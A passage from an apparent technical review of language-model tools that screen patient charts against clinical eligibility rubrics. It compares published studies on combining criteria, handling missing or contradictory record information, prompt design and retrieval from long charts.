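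An early study of prompted screening shows how severe the loss of sensitivity can be. In *Large Language Model Augmented Clinical Trial Screening*, Beattie, Owens and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the charts of head and neck cancer patients at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas, 25 who had enrolled in a trial and 29 who had not. The researchers worded all 14 criteria as requirements, such as "No Pregnancy", so that an eligible patient would meet every one. They compared several prompts, including some that asked for step-by-step reasoning and some that contained a physician's advice.

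GPT-4's median accuracy on individual criteria was 83.8% across the prompts. When patients had to meet all 14 criteria to be eligible, the best prompt classified 65% of them correctly. That was little better than rejecting everyone, which would have been right for 54%. GPT-4 correctly rejected all 29 ineligible patients but identified only 6 of the 25 eligible ones.

One especially damaging criterion required patients to have been free of any other invasive cancer for at least three years. With the median prompt, GPT-4 recognized only 55% of the patients who met it. The strict rule would reject the remaining 45%, whatever the model's answers on the other 13 criteria.

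Beattie and colleagues then scored each patient by the proportion of criteria met. A different GPT-4 prompt worked best for this method, with an AUC of 0.82. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen eligible patient scores higher than a randomly chosen ineligible one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. At the most favorable cut-off, the method found 22 of the 25 eligible patients and wrongly flagged 8 of the 29 others. But the researchers chose that cut-off using the same 54 patients, so the method would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. The sample was also too small to rank the models with confidence. GPT-3.5 did worse on most measures, but its best prompt had a higher AUC, 0.87.

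Both models are long out of date, so these accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest. But requiring a perfect set of answers is still a problem for any model that makes mistakes. Morrison and colleagues also note that requiring patients to match every criterion often excludes some who may still be eligible in practice.

The proportion of criteria a patient meets helps reviewers decide whose chart to read first, but it cannot establish eligibility. A pregnant patient who satisfies the other 13 requirements scores 93%, and the trial still cannot enroll her. One remedy is to give important criteria more weight, which improved results in a study that Morrison and colleagues reviewed. TrialGPT's combined score similarly subtracts a full point if the patient meets any exclusion criterion, and another if they fail any inclusion criterion.

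### Letting the model or code give the verdict

In SCM Navigator, the model applies the combining rule itself and returns the label. In the Bonn system, the model only extracts facts, and Python code then assigns the class. The model works through each report in four steps: diagnosis and cognition; MRI findings; medical history; and systemic diseases and medication. It must supply a value, a short reason and a verbatim quote for each fact.

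The Bonn system agreed with the clinicians' consensus for 94% of the 99 test patients, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90. The two clinicians, working separately, had agreed with that consensus for 92% and 94%. When the researchers replaced the language model with hand-written extraction rules, accuracy fell to 80% and kappa to 0.67. Both versions used the same Python classifier, so the comparison measures how much the language model helps with extracting facts, but doesn't test whether code gives better verdicts than a model would.

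The system found all 16 eligible patients. It made six errors, and in five of them it rejected a patient it should have labeled potentially eligible. The causes included treating psoriasis as an excluding immune disorder and mistaking a diagnosis under consideration for the main one. The researchers regard this caution as a safety feature because clinicians can check the quoted evidence. But clinicians will catch a wrongful rejection only if they also review rejected patients.

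*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* makes a more direct comparison between VERDICT, in which a logic program makes the decision, and systems in which the language model decides. With GPT-4.1 as the language model, VERDICT had an F1 score of 0.900 and the best of the other systems had 0.884. The gap was wider with the weaker GPT-4o-mini, at 0.754 against 0.691. The patient records were short and synthetic, so the scores may not carry over to hospital charts.

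Using code does not guarantee a higher score. On a second dataset, another system that used a logic program scored 0.70 with GPT-5 mini, below the 0.78 of the best system that relied on the model's own judgment. VERDICT scored 0.83. The VERDICT paper attributes the system's advantage over the other logic-based system to how it divides the task, including its separate step for missing information.

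The same paper tested how consistently models follow a stated policy on missing information. Putting the policy in the prompt made little difference. Even when software selected the relevant policy for each gap and a separate step applied it, the models reached the required decision in only 71% to 81% of cases. The models' explanations were also unreliable. When the researchers edited a patient's record to remove the stated reasons for a rejection, even the most responsive system changed its verdict in only 65% of cases. A clinician judged about 80% of the edits valid, so faulty edits may explain some of the unchanged verdicts. If code combines the answers instead, the same answers always give the same verdict, and staff can see which ones produced it.

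How much code helps also depends on the decision. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared small language models with code at following treatment guidelines. On one benchmark, using Qwen3-8B, code raised agreement with the correct conclusion to 96%, from 84% for the best method that left the decision to the model. On another, the gain was under half a percentage point, because the guidelines often left several options open and the model still had to choose among them.

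The structure of a rule also affects how accurately models apply it. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) found that leading models made no errors on 43 immigration scenarios where a person could qualify by any of several routes. They had more difficulty with nested exceptions, where a requirement has an exception and another condition can override that exception. Claude Opus 4.6 got 7 of 68 such scenarios wrong in March 2026, and repeated those errors in all 70 further attempts. Most of the errors had disappeared by April, although the model's name had not changed. The authors work for a company that develops software for applying such rules, and none of the scenarios were medical.

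TrialGPT provides some evidence for using the model's overall judgement. GPT-4's own eligibility score had an AUC of 0.79 at ruling out unsuitable trials for a patient, compared with 0.68 for the best simple percentage of criteria. Adding the percentages to the model's scores raised the AUC only to 0.80. However, the percentages treated every criterion as equally important, so this was a weak test of how well code can combine criteria.

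Letting the model give the label is reasonable for a rule as simple as Stanford's. All five models that Wang and colleagues tried gave the label themselves, so the study doesn't show whether code would have done better. When every criterion must hold, or the rule involves counts or exceptions, it is safer to have the model answer each criterion with a quote and have code combine the answers. Code would also treat the overlap between Stanford's two hypertension entries the same way for every patient, whereas a model might give either label.

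## What to do when the record does not say

Hospital staff write charts to care for patients, so a chart may lack a fact that a screening criterion depends on. The rubric has to specify what the tool should conclude when a fact is missing. A sensible rule depends on how likely staff were to record the fact if it were true, and on how serious a wrong guess would be.

### Four states of the record

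For any one criterion, the chart can be in one of four states. The examples are invented.

| State | Example for heart failure | Criterion-level answer |
|---|---|---|
| Documented as present | "Heart failure, stable on furosemide" | Met |
| Documented as absent | "No history of heart failure" | Not met |
| Not mentioned | The cardiac history covers only blood pressure | Depends on the policy for silence |
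| Contradictory or out of date | The diagnosis list includes heart failure, but a later cardiology letter blames the symptoms on asthma | Unknown until someone decides which source to trust |

Language models often have trouble distinguishing a chart that records a finding as absent from one that does not mention it. Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, compared three wordings of the same extraction task and found that most of the disagreement on yes-or-no findings came from this distinction.

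Coded fields can record some of these states. HL7, which publishes widely used standards for exchanging health records, lets hospitals code a diagnosis as confirmed or refuted, and as active, in remission, resolved or unknown. A separate HL7 list gives reasons for a missing value, such as that nobody asked the patient, the patient did not know, or the patient declined to answer.

A documented "no" may not be where a tool looks for it, however. HL7 turned down a request, *Condition needs an "absent" status distinct from "refuted"*, to add an "absent" status to its format for diagnoses. It replied that answers to checklist questions, such as whether a patient has a history of hypertension, belong in questionnaires or observations. A tool that reads only the diagnosis list would therefore treat a recorded "no" as missing information.

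Contradictions in the record require a rule about which source to trust. *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026), a study of projects that used language models to extract data from patient notes, found that the models generally interpreted notes well, but that it was harder to decide which notes to give them and how to weigh conflicting information. One project needed the diagnosis section of pathology reports to take priority over the clinical history, but instructing the model to use only that section worked imperfectly.

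Old information is a problem for only some criteria. A five-year-old diagnosis of type 1 diabetes is still good evidence, but a kidney test of the same age is weak evidence of current kidney function. The rubric can set a maximum age for each kind of evidence and treat anything older as unknown.

### When silence is evidence of absence

A missing entry justifies a firm "no" only if the source covers everything the question asks about. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, give the example of a complete list of a conference's main-track papers, which cannot rule out that a paper with a certain title appeared elsewhere at the conference. Similarly, a complete list of active medications can show that a patient is not taking a biologic now, but not that they never took one.

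Few clinical notes are complete in this sense, so the lack of a mention usually makes a condition less likely without ruling it out. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition and notes mention it for 90% of those patients. Among 1,000 patients, 100 have the condition, and the notes omit it for 10 of them. If staff never write about conditions a patient lacks, the notes of the other 900 do not mention it either. The chance that a patient whose notes do not mention the condition has it is therefore 10 in 910, or 1.1%. If notes mention the condition for only 50% of the patients who have it, the chance is 50 in 950, or 5.3%.

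In general, if *p* is the share of patients with the condition and *m* is the share of those patients whose notes mention it, the chance that remains after a silent note is:

*p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)]

The calculation changes if staff also record absences. If they write "no heart failure" for half of the 900 patients without it, only 450 of those patients have notes that don't mention it. The chance that a patient has heart failure when the notes don't mention it then rises from 1.1% to 2.2% at the higher mention rate, and from 5.3% to 10% at the lower one. At the lower rate, silence is no evidence either way, because 10% of patients had the condition to begin with. Silence is evidence of absence only when staff are more likely to mention the condition in patients who have it than to rule it out in writing for those who don't.

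Small chances also add up across criteria. If a note mentions none of ten independent conditions like the one in the first calculation, the patient has about a 10% chance of having at least one of them. At the 50% mention rate, the chance is 42%. Omissions also tend to occur together, since a hurried note may leave out the whole medical history. Thin anesthesia notes later accounted for two of SCM Navigator's apparent misses.

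A hospital can estimate the mention rate from its own charts. For example, it could take patients whose diabetes is clear from laboratory results or prescriptions, then count how many of their pre-operative notes mention diabetes. It should estimate the rate separately for each type of note, because anesthesiologists and physical therapists record different things.

### Whether models notice the gap

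A tool can apply a policy for missing information only if the model detects that something is missing, and early models often did not. *Improving Patient Pre-screening for Clinical Trials* (Den Hamer, Schoor and colleagues, 2023) tested InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, on ten invented patient summaries and 146 trials with 4,135 criteria. For each criterion, the model first assessed whether the summary contained enough information, then whether the patient qualified.

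The model's first judgement, whether the patient summary contained enough information to decide, was right for 72% of the criteria. It wrongly ruled patients out on 220 criteria, in 187 cases because it judged the information adequate when it was not. The system found only 32 of the 65 trials that suited the patients. The researchers proposed having a physician check only the 328 criteria, out of 4,135, on which the model ruled a patient out. This would recover all the missed trials if the physician caught every mistake.

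Models newer than InstructGPT still make this kind of error. Min and colleagues gave three fairly small models 2,500 pairs of questions. The questions in each pair had the same wording and facts, and differed only in how complete the source was. Without special instructions, the models gave an unjustified "no" in 37% to 76% of the cases where the right answer was "unknown".

Prompting often replaced one error with another. Adding an instruction to favor "unknown" to a prompt that already explained the rule cut Qwen3.5-9B's unjustified "no" answers from 27% to 13%, but raised its unnecessary "unknown" answers from 13% to 31%. The models did worst when the only clue that a source was incomplete was its type. With the four main prompts, no model correctly answered "unknown" in more than 28% of these cases. This is a concern for chart screening because clinical notes rarely include a warning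 that they are incomplete.

### JEV and Qwen Flash

In *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?*, He, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared two current systems, JEV and Qwen Flash, on clinical questions covering 2,048 patient-condition pairs and found a large difference between them. JEV, made by the company TypeSafe, selects from a list of permitted answers and gives a probability for each, but writes no explanation. Qwen Flash is a conventional language model. The researchers restricted it to the same answers and, in the main comparison, turned off its extended reasoning.

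The pairs came from three sources. The TrialGPT annotations supplied 774, based largely on synthetic patient summaries. Another 322 were questions that a model wrote about hospital notes in the MIMIC-III database and people then reviewed. The remaining 952 came from manually annotated questions about records in its successor, MIMIC-IV, for a trial of the blood thinner apixaban.

Both systems could answer "met", "not met" or "insufficient", and the TrialGPT pairs also allowed "not applicable". "Met" meant that the stated condition was true of the patient, even for an exclusion criterion. "Insufficient" meant that evidence was missing, and the researchers did not use low probabilities to assign it.

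The rule for missing information varied by source. For the TrialGPT pairs, the systems could infer that a patient did not have an important condition if staff would normally have recorded it, but they were told not to treat every omission as an absence, or every omission as insufficient information. For the MIMIC questions, the systems had to follow any default rule in the question. "Insufficient" therefore had a somewhat different meaning in each dataset, which is a good reason to read the results separately.

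The table covers only the "insufficient" label. Recall is the share of truly insufficient cases that the system identified, and precision is the share of its "insufficient" answers that were correct. The figures are for batched questions, where the system received all the questions about a patient's record in one request.

| Source | Truly insufficient cases | JEV recall | Qwen recall | JEV precision | Qwen precision |
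|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrialGPT | 243 | 67.5% | 49.0% | 64.6% | 81.5% |
| MIMIC-III | 142 | 56.3% | 9.9% | 88.9% | 87.5% |
| MIMIC-IV | 30 | 96.7% | 83.3% | 46.0% | 51.0% |

On MIMIC-III, Qwen gave a definite answer in 128 of the 142 cases where the record did not support one. In one case, the question was whether the patient had visual symptoms before admission, but the note described only a current neurological examination. Qwen answered "not met" and JEV answered "insufficient". This difference in handling missing evidence largely explains JEV's lead in macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each label) on that dataset, 0.768 to 0.534.

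On the other two datasets, the overall scores were almost equal. JEV found more of the gaps in the TrialGPT pairs, but also answered "insufficient" for 80 of the 495 pairs with a definite "met" or "not met" answer, compared with 25 for Qwen. In one contradictory record, an early test showed an abnormal platelet count, which a later assessment described as probably a mistake. JEV still answered that the patient had a bleeding tendency or blood disorder, while Qwen correctly answered "not met".

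All 30 cases behind the MIMIC-IV figures for insufficient information come from one question, whether the patient's lowest recorded ejection fraction (the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat) was 40% or less. The figures show how well the systems notice that this one measurement is missing, but they are little evidence of how well the systems notice other gaps.

Batching barely changed JEV's accuracy. On MIMIC-IV, it reduced the median time per patient record from 18.3 seconds to 1.4. Qwen's macro-F1 on that dataset rose by 8 points, and its recall of "insufficient" rose from 40% to 83%. Batching corrected 48 of Qwen's errors but introduced 27 new ones. The researchers ran each version only once, so some of the changes may be random. They could not properly test batching on MIMIC-III because nearly every record had only one question.

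Extended reasoning, in which the model generates intermediate steps before its answer, did not reliably help Qwen. Its macro-F1 rose by 2.4 points on TrialGPT and 3.0 on MIMIC-III but fell by 2.9 on MIMIC-IV, and all three changes were small enough to be chance. On TrialGPT, Qwen got 19 more answers right overall but correctly identified six fewer cases of insufficient information. On MIMIC-IV, it got one more answer right overall but identified five fewer of these cases. Reasoning also made each job take two to four times as long. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy could turn reasoning on and get a tool that more often fails to notice when the record lacks the needed information.

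### Default to Negative

The simplest policy is to treat a criterion as not met unless the chart supports it. Wang and colleagues chose this policy for SCM Navigator and also asked the model to note any possible gap in the record. In their general instructions (Appendix 1), they told the model not to make assumptions, infer missing details or use outside knowledge.

The task-specific prompt contains the criteria but nothing about missing information. The prompt for converting the model's first answer into fixed fields forbids adding new facts, so the advice to review a patient manually will probably appear only if the first answer mentions the gap. Neither prompt has instructions for cases where the note and the medication list disagree.

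Defaulting to Negative creates no extra work for reviewers. It is less risky at Stanford than in many other uses because one documented illness can be enough for an Affirmative label, and surgeons can still ask for a hospitalist later. Patients with the least complete charts, such as those who recently moved from another health system, are the most likely to lose out.

Treating a criterion as not met when the chart does not mention it can be dangerous for exclusion criteria. If a chart does not mention a recent heart attack, the patient stays in consideration for a trial that might harm them. Staff would need to confirm before enrollment that the patient has not had one.

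### Default to Maybe

A more cautious policy sends every patient with a gap to a reviewer, but the number of reviews rises quickly with the number of criteria. If ten criteria must all be settled, each is undocumented for 5% of patients, and the gaps are independent, about 40% of patients (1 − 0.95^10) would need review because of missing information alone. If each criterion is undocumented for only 1% of patients, the share is still nearly 10%.

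The burden is smaller if the gaps occur mostly in the same patients. At the extreme, the same 5% of patients would account for all the gaps. A tool can also ignore gaps that could not change the label.

The remaining reviews go faster if the output specifies what information is missing. *The Daily Dose* (2026) describes a radiation oncology tool that lists, for each trial, the criteria a patient meets separately from those it could not determine. *Toward an AI Reasoning-Enabled System for Patient-Clinical Trial Matching* (2025) presents a system that has a separate overall label, "Need More Information", and recommends follow-up tests. A reviewer can then distinguish patients with missing information from those whose charts are complete but whose eligibility is borderline.

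A confidence score might help prioritize reviews. Fang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 edit patient profiles by removing either facts that a trial's criteria depended on or facts irrelevant to the trial. Their matching system's confidence fell when the relevant facts were missing and barely changed when the irrelevant ones were. But each edit removed the information completely, whereas a real chart may contain part of what is needed to judge a criterion.

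### A default for each criterion

A single default for missing information does not suit every criterion, because some criteria are documented more thoroughly than others. When Den Hamer and colleagues judged whether a summary contained enough information, they assumed that the physician had included everything relevant to the patient's disease except gene mutations and protein expression. For criteria unrelated to that disease, they treated missing information as unknown.

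*SatIR* uses a language model to set defaults for missing facts. The system assumes that staff would have recorded anything important about a patient, so the model judges whether each missing fact is important enough that its omission suggests it is untrue. For example, a patient whose record gives only "appendicitis" can match a trial for acute appendicitis, because the writer may have left out the word "acute". The same patient does not match a trial for ruptured suppurative appendicitis, because staff would almost certainly have recorded something so serious.

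The weakness is that importance is a judgement, and the paper acknowledges that medicine has no formal definition of it. *SatIR* stores each judgement so that experts can inspect it. A hospital with a short, fixed rubric could have its clinicians set the defaults instead. The table illustrates such defaults for four of the Stanford criteria, though no hospital has tested them.

| Criterion | Default when the record is silent | Reason |
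|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | Not met if the anesthesia note has a completed cardiac history, otherwise unknown | Anesthesiologists have a strong reason to record it |
| Biologics | Not met if staff have recently checked the medication list, otherwise unknown | The list may omit drugs from an outside infusion clinic |
| Asthma with a flare-up in the last 12 months | Unknown if the note mentions asthma but gives no date | Notes often give the diagnosis without its recent course |
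| Dementia or cognitive impairment | Unknown for the oldest patients | Many people with memory problems have no diagnosis |

These defaults take more work to write and need updating when a note template changes. They are still the best starting point for most hospitals, because they limit manual review to cases where missing information is least informative. A hospital can check the clinicians' assumptions against the mention rates in its own charts.

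### Fetching more data

The missing fact may be elsewhere in the chart. *On Using Large Language Models to Enhance Clinically-Driven Missing Data Recovery Algorithms* (2025) describes an attempt to fill gaps in the allostatic load index, a measure of the wear of chronic stress on the body. Patients were missing an average of four components of the index. The researchers substituted related diagnosis codes for the missing values and used a language model to generate more search terms for finding those codes.

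At least one of two clinicians accepted 243 (88%) of the 275 codes that the model's terms matched in patients' records. With the clinicians' corrections, the expanded list matched 15% more diagnoses than the original. The clinicians also rejected some matches from their colleagues' original list, including diabetes insipidus, a disorder of water balance unrelated to blood sugar, and family history of a disease, which does not show that the patient has it.

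Giving the model more of the chart takes more time and money, and can also make the model less likely to recognize that the record lacks an answer. In *ClinTraceBench*, Wang, Zhao and Zhao (2026) asked four models 1,500 questions about facts that the patient's record did not contain. The models correctly said that the information was insufficient 92% of the time when given only the most recent visit, but 76% of the time when given the full history. A more lenient reading of the answers narrowed the gap to 93% against 84%. Many of the wrong answers were invented values.

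The models were still far better at finding recorded facts when they had the full history. On questions about a laboratory result from a given date, they scored 78% to 84% with the full history and 12% to 16% with only the last visit. The records were synthetic conversations that a language model had written from real hospital data, so the exact figures may not apply to ordinary charts. A practical compromise is to search the rest of the chart only for the missing fact, and to require a quote and a date for anything the model finds.

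### Asking the investigator

Some facts are missing from the chart, and someone has to ask for them. Kern cites studies in which 20% to 25% of patients could not be classified at prescreening because their data were incomplete or ambiguous. Staff usually resolve these cases outside the automated system. Kern designed TrialTriage to email the question to the trial's investigator and use the reply.

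The system sorts patients into eligible, not eligible and ambiguous. For each ambiguous case, it emails the investigator to identify the missing or unclear information. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judges whether the reply contains anything usable and extracts the new facts. The system then reclassifies the patient using the fixed eligibility rules. If the investigator does not reply within 24 hours, the system sends a reminder. After another 24 hours without a reply, it refers the case for manual review.

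Language models invented all 90 of Kern's test cases. Kern tried the email exchange on only six of them and played the investigator. Four replies supplied the missing facts, and the system reclassified all four patients as eligible. The other two replies were statements such as "data not available", and the system correctly left those cases ambiguous. Every reply arrived within 24 hours, so the system never had to send a reminder. The test shows that the software can carry out the exchange, but not whether busy investigators would answer or how well the system would handle a vague or partial reply.

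People can also overlook gaps. Five experienced reviewers classified 30 of Kern's cases and made five errors in 150 decisions. In one, a reviewer rejected a patient whose bilirubin result was missing. In another, a reviewer accepted a written description of the patient's fitness although the rules required a numerical score. Under their instructions, the reviewers should have marked both cases as ambiguous.

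At the 40% gap rate calculated above, an investigator in a real trial could receive emails with questions about 40 of every 100 patients. TrialTriage would be more practical if it first searched the chart, then asked only about facts that could still change the patient's eligibility.

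## Choosing the records, writing the prompt and parsing the answer

Before a model can apply a rubric, developers have to choose which parts of the chart to send it, write the instructions, and set up software to parse the reply. SCM Navigator follows a fixed sequence with two language model calls. Other systems search the whole chart or assess each criterion separately, which can find more information but is usually more expensive.

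### One case through SCM Navigator

In an invented example, a 71-year-old woman will have a spinal fusion at Stanford's main hospital tomorrow and stay for two nights. An anesthesiologist evaluated her 12 days before the operation and wrote a note that mentions heart failure and asthma.

The software checks the patient's coded data and finds none of the three reasons for an automatic Negative. It also collects the anesthesiologist's pre-operative evaluation and her active medication list, inserts both into a prompt that is otherwise the same for every patient, and sends the prompt to o3-mini. The whole process runs on ChatEHR, Stanford's platform for giving language models secure access to health records.

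The model replies in ordinary text. For this patient, the reply should give the label Affirmative and quote the line about heart failure. A second call to a model then converts the reply into JSON, a format that other programs can read, with one field for the label and one for the explanation. Wang and colleagues used a second call to keep the clinical question separate from the formatting.

The software saves both fields in the patient's chart, and her name and label appear on a list of the next day's elective operations. A hospitalist reviews the list and selects "Yes" or "No" to record whether they expect to co-manage her. Selecting "No" brings up an optional comment box.

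The second call works only from the first reply, so it cannot catch a quotation that does not appear in the chart. Ordinary code could search the two documents for the quoted words and send the case to a person if there is no match.

A tool can also get structured output from a single call. He and colleagues gave Qwen Flash a strict schema, which specified the fields and values its reply had to use. Older models were less reliable at producing such formats. In 2024, Wornow and colleagues could get valid output from Llama-2 only after dropping two of the five fields they requested.

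Whichever method a hospital uses, it needs a rule for replies that the software cannot read. Murin excluded such records from the analysis, which is reasonable in research, but a screening tool that did the same would drop patients without anyone noticing. Stanford records these replies as Maybe by default, which keeps the patients on the hospitalists' list.

### Fixed steps instead of an agent

Wang and colleagues call SCM Navigator an "agentic workflow", but Stanford's developers fixed its steps in code. In a more autonomous agent, the model would choose which notes to open, whether to look for a heart scan and when to stop searching. The developers wanted a tool that behaved predictably and that staff could audit, without the extra cost, complexity and variation of an autonomous agent.

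When a physician questions a label, staff know exactly which two documents the model received and can run the same prompt on them again. But the tool cannot retrieve other records that those documents mention, such as a cardiology letter cited in the anesthesia note.

Agents also add places where a system can fail. Scout, a tool at Duke University's health system, answers clinicians' questions about a patient's record by searching it in several steps. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a rare fault that Scout's developers found in May 2026. The search could fail partway through, and the only check for evidence ran after the search finished, so Scout could in principle have written an answer with no evidence to support it. The developers moved the check to just before the final answer and added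 two tests that run before every new release. A fixed workflow needs a similar check, because a document such as an anesthesia note can fail to load.

### The parts of the Stanford prompt

The instructions that Wang and colleagues published combine several functions, which the table separates.

| Function | What the instructions contain |
|---|---|
| Role and general rules | The model is a careful medical assistant, must rely only on what the chart supports and must verify its conclusions |
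| Task | Decide whether a surgical patient qualifies for "a special medical program" |
| Rubric | Ten Affirmative criteria, divided into medical history and current problems, followed by four Maybe criteria |
| Record | The anesthesia note and medication list |
| Decision rule | How to get from the criteria to one of the three labels |
| Evidence | A summary of the patient's problems, a direct quote and the numbers of the criteria met |
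| Output format | A label and brief explanation, which the second prompt converts to JSON |

The model's role and the general rules are in a system prompt, a set of instructions that stays the same for every case. Another hospital service could keep the system prompt and replace only the task and rubric.

The prompt omits the fact that the "special medical program" is co-management by a hospitalist. This may make the model less likely to substitute its own judgment of who needs a hospitalist, and the prompt also ends with an instruction to apply only the listed criteria. But the omission leaves the model with less context for interpreting ambiguous entries.

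Requiring a quote from the chart lets a hospitalist check an Affirmative label quickly. It is less useful for a Negative label, because a chart that doesn't mention any of the criteria may have no sentence to quote. Someone has to read the documents to check that label.

The prompt includes a question about asthma flare-ups in the past 12 months but has no place for the current date or the date of surgery, so the model has to work out the date from the documents, if they contain one. This would be easy to fix. Callies and colleagues include the date in their prompt and tell the model to be especially careful with criteria that specify a time period.

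Developers also have to decide whether to ask for the explanation before or after the answer. Stanford asks for the answer first. Wornow et al. and Callies et al. ask for the explanation first, so that the model generates its reasoning before it answers. The order probably matters less for a reasoning model such as o3-mini, which generates intermediate steps before it replies.

Wornow and colleagues found that asking GPT-4 for a rationale slightly reduced its accuracy. Two clinicians reviewed 486 of the rationales. They judged 89% of them fully correct when GPT-4's decision matched the n2c2 label, and 67% when it did not. Some of the mismatches may have been due to wrong labels or ambiguous cases. Even so, a reviewer should check the quoted evidence rather than rely on how convincing the explanation sounds.

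In the same study, GPT-4 did worse with one worked example than with none, possibly because the example more than doubled the length of the prompt and most of the added text was irrelevant. Stanford's prompt contains no worked examples.

### An illustrative prompt and output

The prompt, records and output below are invented, and no hospital has tested them. They use the patient from the start of this section and three simplified criteria. Unlike with Stanford's prompt, the model gives a separate answer for each criterion, and code assigns the label.

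> Today is March 3, 2026. The patient's operation is on March 4, 2026. Using only the records below, answer "met", "not met" or "unknown" for each criterion.
>
> 1. Heart failure, past or present.
> 2. COPD as a current diagnosis, with a daily maintenance inhaler on the medication list.
> 3. Asthma with a flare-up in the 365 days before the operation.
>
> Answer "not met" only if the records rule the criterion out. If they do not settle it, answer "unknown" and state what is missing. For every answer, copy the most relevant words from the records, if there are any, and name the document. Do not give an overall verdict.
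>
> Anesthesia evaluation, February 20, 2026: Heart failure, stable on furosemide. No COPD. Asthma, flare-up last year treated with prednisone.
>
> Active medications, March 3, 2026: furosemide, budesonide-formoterol inhaler, albuterol inhaler.

A correct reply would look like this:

```json
{
  "heart_failure": {
    "answer": "met",
    "quote": "Heart failure, stable on furosemide",
    "source": "Anesthesia evaluation, February 20, 2026"
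  },
  "copd_with_maintenance_inhaler": {
    "answer": "not met",
    "quote": "No COPD",
    "source": "Anesthesia evaluation, February 20, 2026"
  },
  "recent_asthma_flare_up": {
    "answer": "unknown",
    "quote": "flare-up last year",
    "source": "Anesthesia evaluation, February 20, 2026",
    "missing": "Date of the flare-up"
  }
}
```

"Last year" could mean January 2025, which is outside the 365-day window, or December 2025, which is inside it. If meeting any one criterion is enough, code would label the patient Affirmative because of her heart failure, and nobody would need to find the date.

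### Choosing what the model reads

The table compares four ways of supplying the record.

| Method | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Selected notes | Facts that staff recorded elsewhere or later | Low and predictable |
| Retrieval of passages | Relevant passages that the search ranks too low, and the context around a passage | Moderate, because the amount of text has a limit |
| Whole chart | Details that the model overlooks in a long text, and the oldest notes if the chart is too long | High, and rises with the length of the chart |
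| Search by an agent | Notes that the agent never opens | Varies between patients |

Stanford uses selected notes, which suits its rubric because an anesthesiologist has good reason to record heart disease, diabetes and most of the other listed conditions. But the anesthesiologist's evaluation can be up to 30 days old when the tool reads it, and it cannot include complications that develop during or after surgery. Wang and colleagues also note that patients who arrive through the emergency department may have conditions that staff discover only later.

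The original TrialGPT starts with a short summary of one patient and looks for suitable trials. Syed, Hamidi and colleagues (2026), in *Translating evidence into practice*, adapted it to start with one trial and look for patients in real records at UT Health San Antonio. They replaced its commercial model with Mistral 7B, a small model that runs on the hospital's own computers, so no patient data had to leave the institution.

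The system read only progress notes, which covered 308 visits by 149 patients. It scored each visit separately and then combined the scores for each patient. Compared with expert review, it found 9 of the 11 eligible patients and wrongly flagged 3 of the 138 others. A trial screener who reviewed the 55 patients with moderate or high scores found only 4 of the same 11. With so few eligible patients, the system's true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 95%. Scoring visits separately also does not capture how events at different visits relate in time. If one note records that a patient started a drug and a later note records that they stopped, the system may still treat the patient as taking it.

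#### Retrieving passages

Retrieval selects passages from a long chart for the main model to read. Software divides the chart into passages, and a small embedding model converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The embedding model also converts the criterion, and the software selects the passages whose numbers are most similar to the criterion's. A search for "heart failure" can therefore find "reduced ejection fraction", even though the phrases share no words.

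Wornow and colleagues tested retrieval with GPT-4 on the n2c2 notes, giving the model between one and ten passages at a time, each up to 512 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). With retrieval, GPT-4 could beat the 2018 winner on one of the two main scores while processing roughly a third to a half as many tokens as with the full notes. It needed the full notes to beat the winner on the other score. Each patient had only two to five notes, so this was a limited test of searching a large chart.

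Callies and colleagues retrieved images of whole pages instead of passages of text. GPT-4o detected tables, pictures, graphs or handwriting, which ordinary text extraction can garble, in 46% of 1,000 pages from their research sites' records. Their system first retrieves the page most relevant to the trial's main condition, and GPT-4o uses it to rule out clearly unsuitable patients. For the remaining patients, the system retrieves more pages for each criterion, and o1 reads them as images.

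Experienced coordinators usually know where in a chart to look, so Callies and colleagues had a model write up to four retrieval guidelines for each criterion. When runs with and without the guidelines used the same number of pages, the guidelines had almost no benefit and sometimes made the results worse. They had seemed to help the system find more of the criteria that patients met in the n2c2 data, but the system retrieved a set of pages for every guideline, so it was also reading more pages.

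No retrieval method performed as well as sending all the notes. Sending everything cost an average of 15 cents and took 24.8 seconds per criterion, compared with 9 cents and 19 seconds for the top three results per guideline. Saving 6 cents is hard to justify if it means missing eligible patients, but n2c2 records are short. Records uploaded by the research sites averaged 28 pages, and a hospital chart can be much longer.

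#### Long hospital charts

*A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) tested retrieval on much longer charts. It used 508 questions that a physician might ask when admitting a patient, based on the records of Stanford patients. The median chart had 400 notes and the largest had 9,319. Nine models answered the questions using recent notes, a keyword search, a search by meaning or an agent that ran its own searches.

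Searching by meaning found at least as many of the relevant facts as filling the model's input with recent notes, and it used 69% fewer tokens on average. With Claude Opus 4.7, it would cut the cost of running the whole benchmark by about 86%. Keyword search gave inconsistent results. The agent did no better than searching by meaning, and with Claude Opus 4.7 it found fewer facts than the model found from recent notes alone.

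Even the best combination omitted roughly a fifth of the facts in the reference answers, so a model can miss information even when the search is good. This figure is not a screening error rate, because the questions needed written answers that typically combined five facts. For 63 of the questions, the earliest evidence was more than 180,000 tokens back in the record, so a tool that reads only recent notes may miss it.

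*ObGynLongBench* (2026), which tested three Qwen3.5 models on long patient records, also found that retrieval was nearly as accurate as reading the full record and used far fewer tokens. Favoring recent records helped with decisions about the patient's current situation but could miss older evidence. Summarizing the record in stages used the most tokens and was no more accurate overall than reading it directly. Unlike Cahoon and colleagues' study, it found an advantage in having the model identify the decision first and then search for the evidence. The two studies used different models and tasks, so it is still unclear when an agent is worth the extra complexity.

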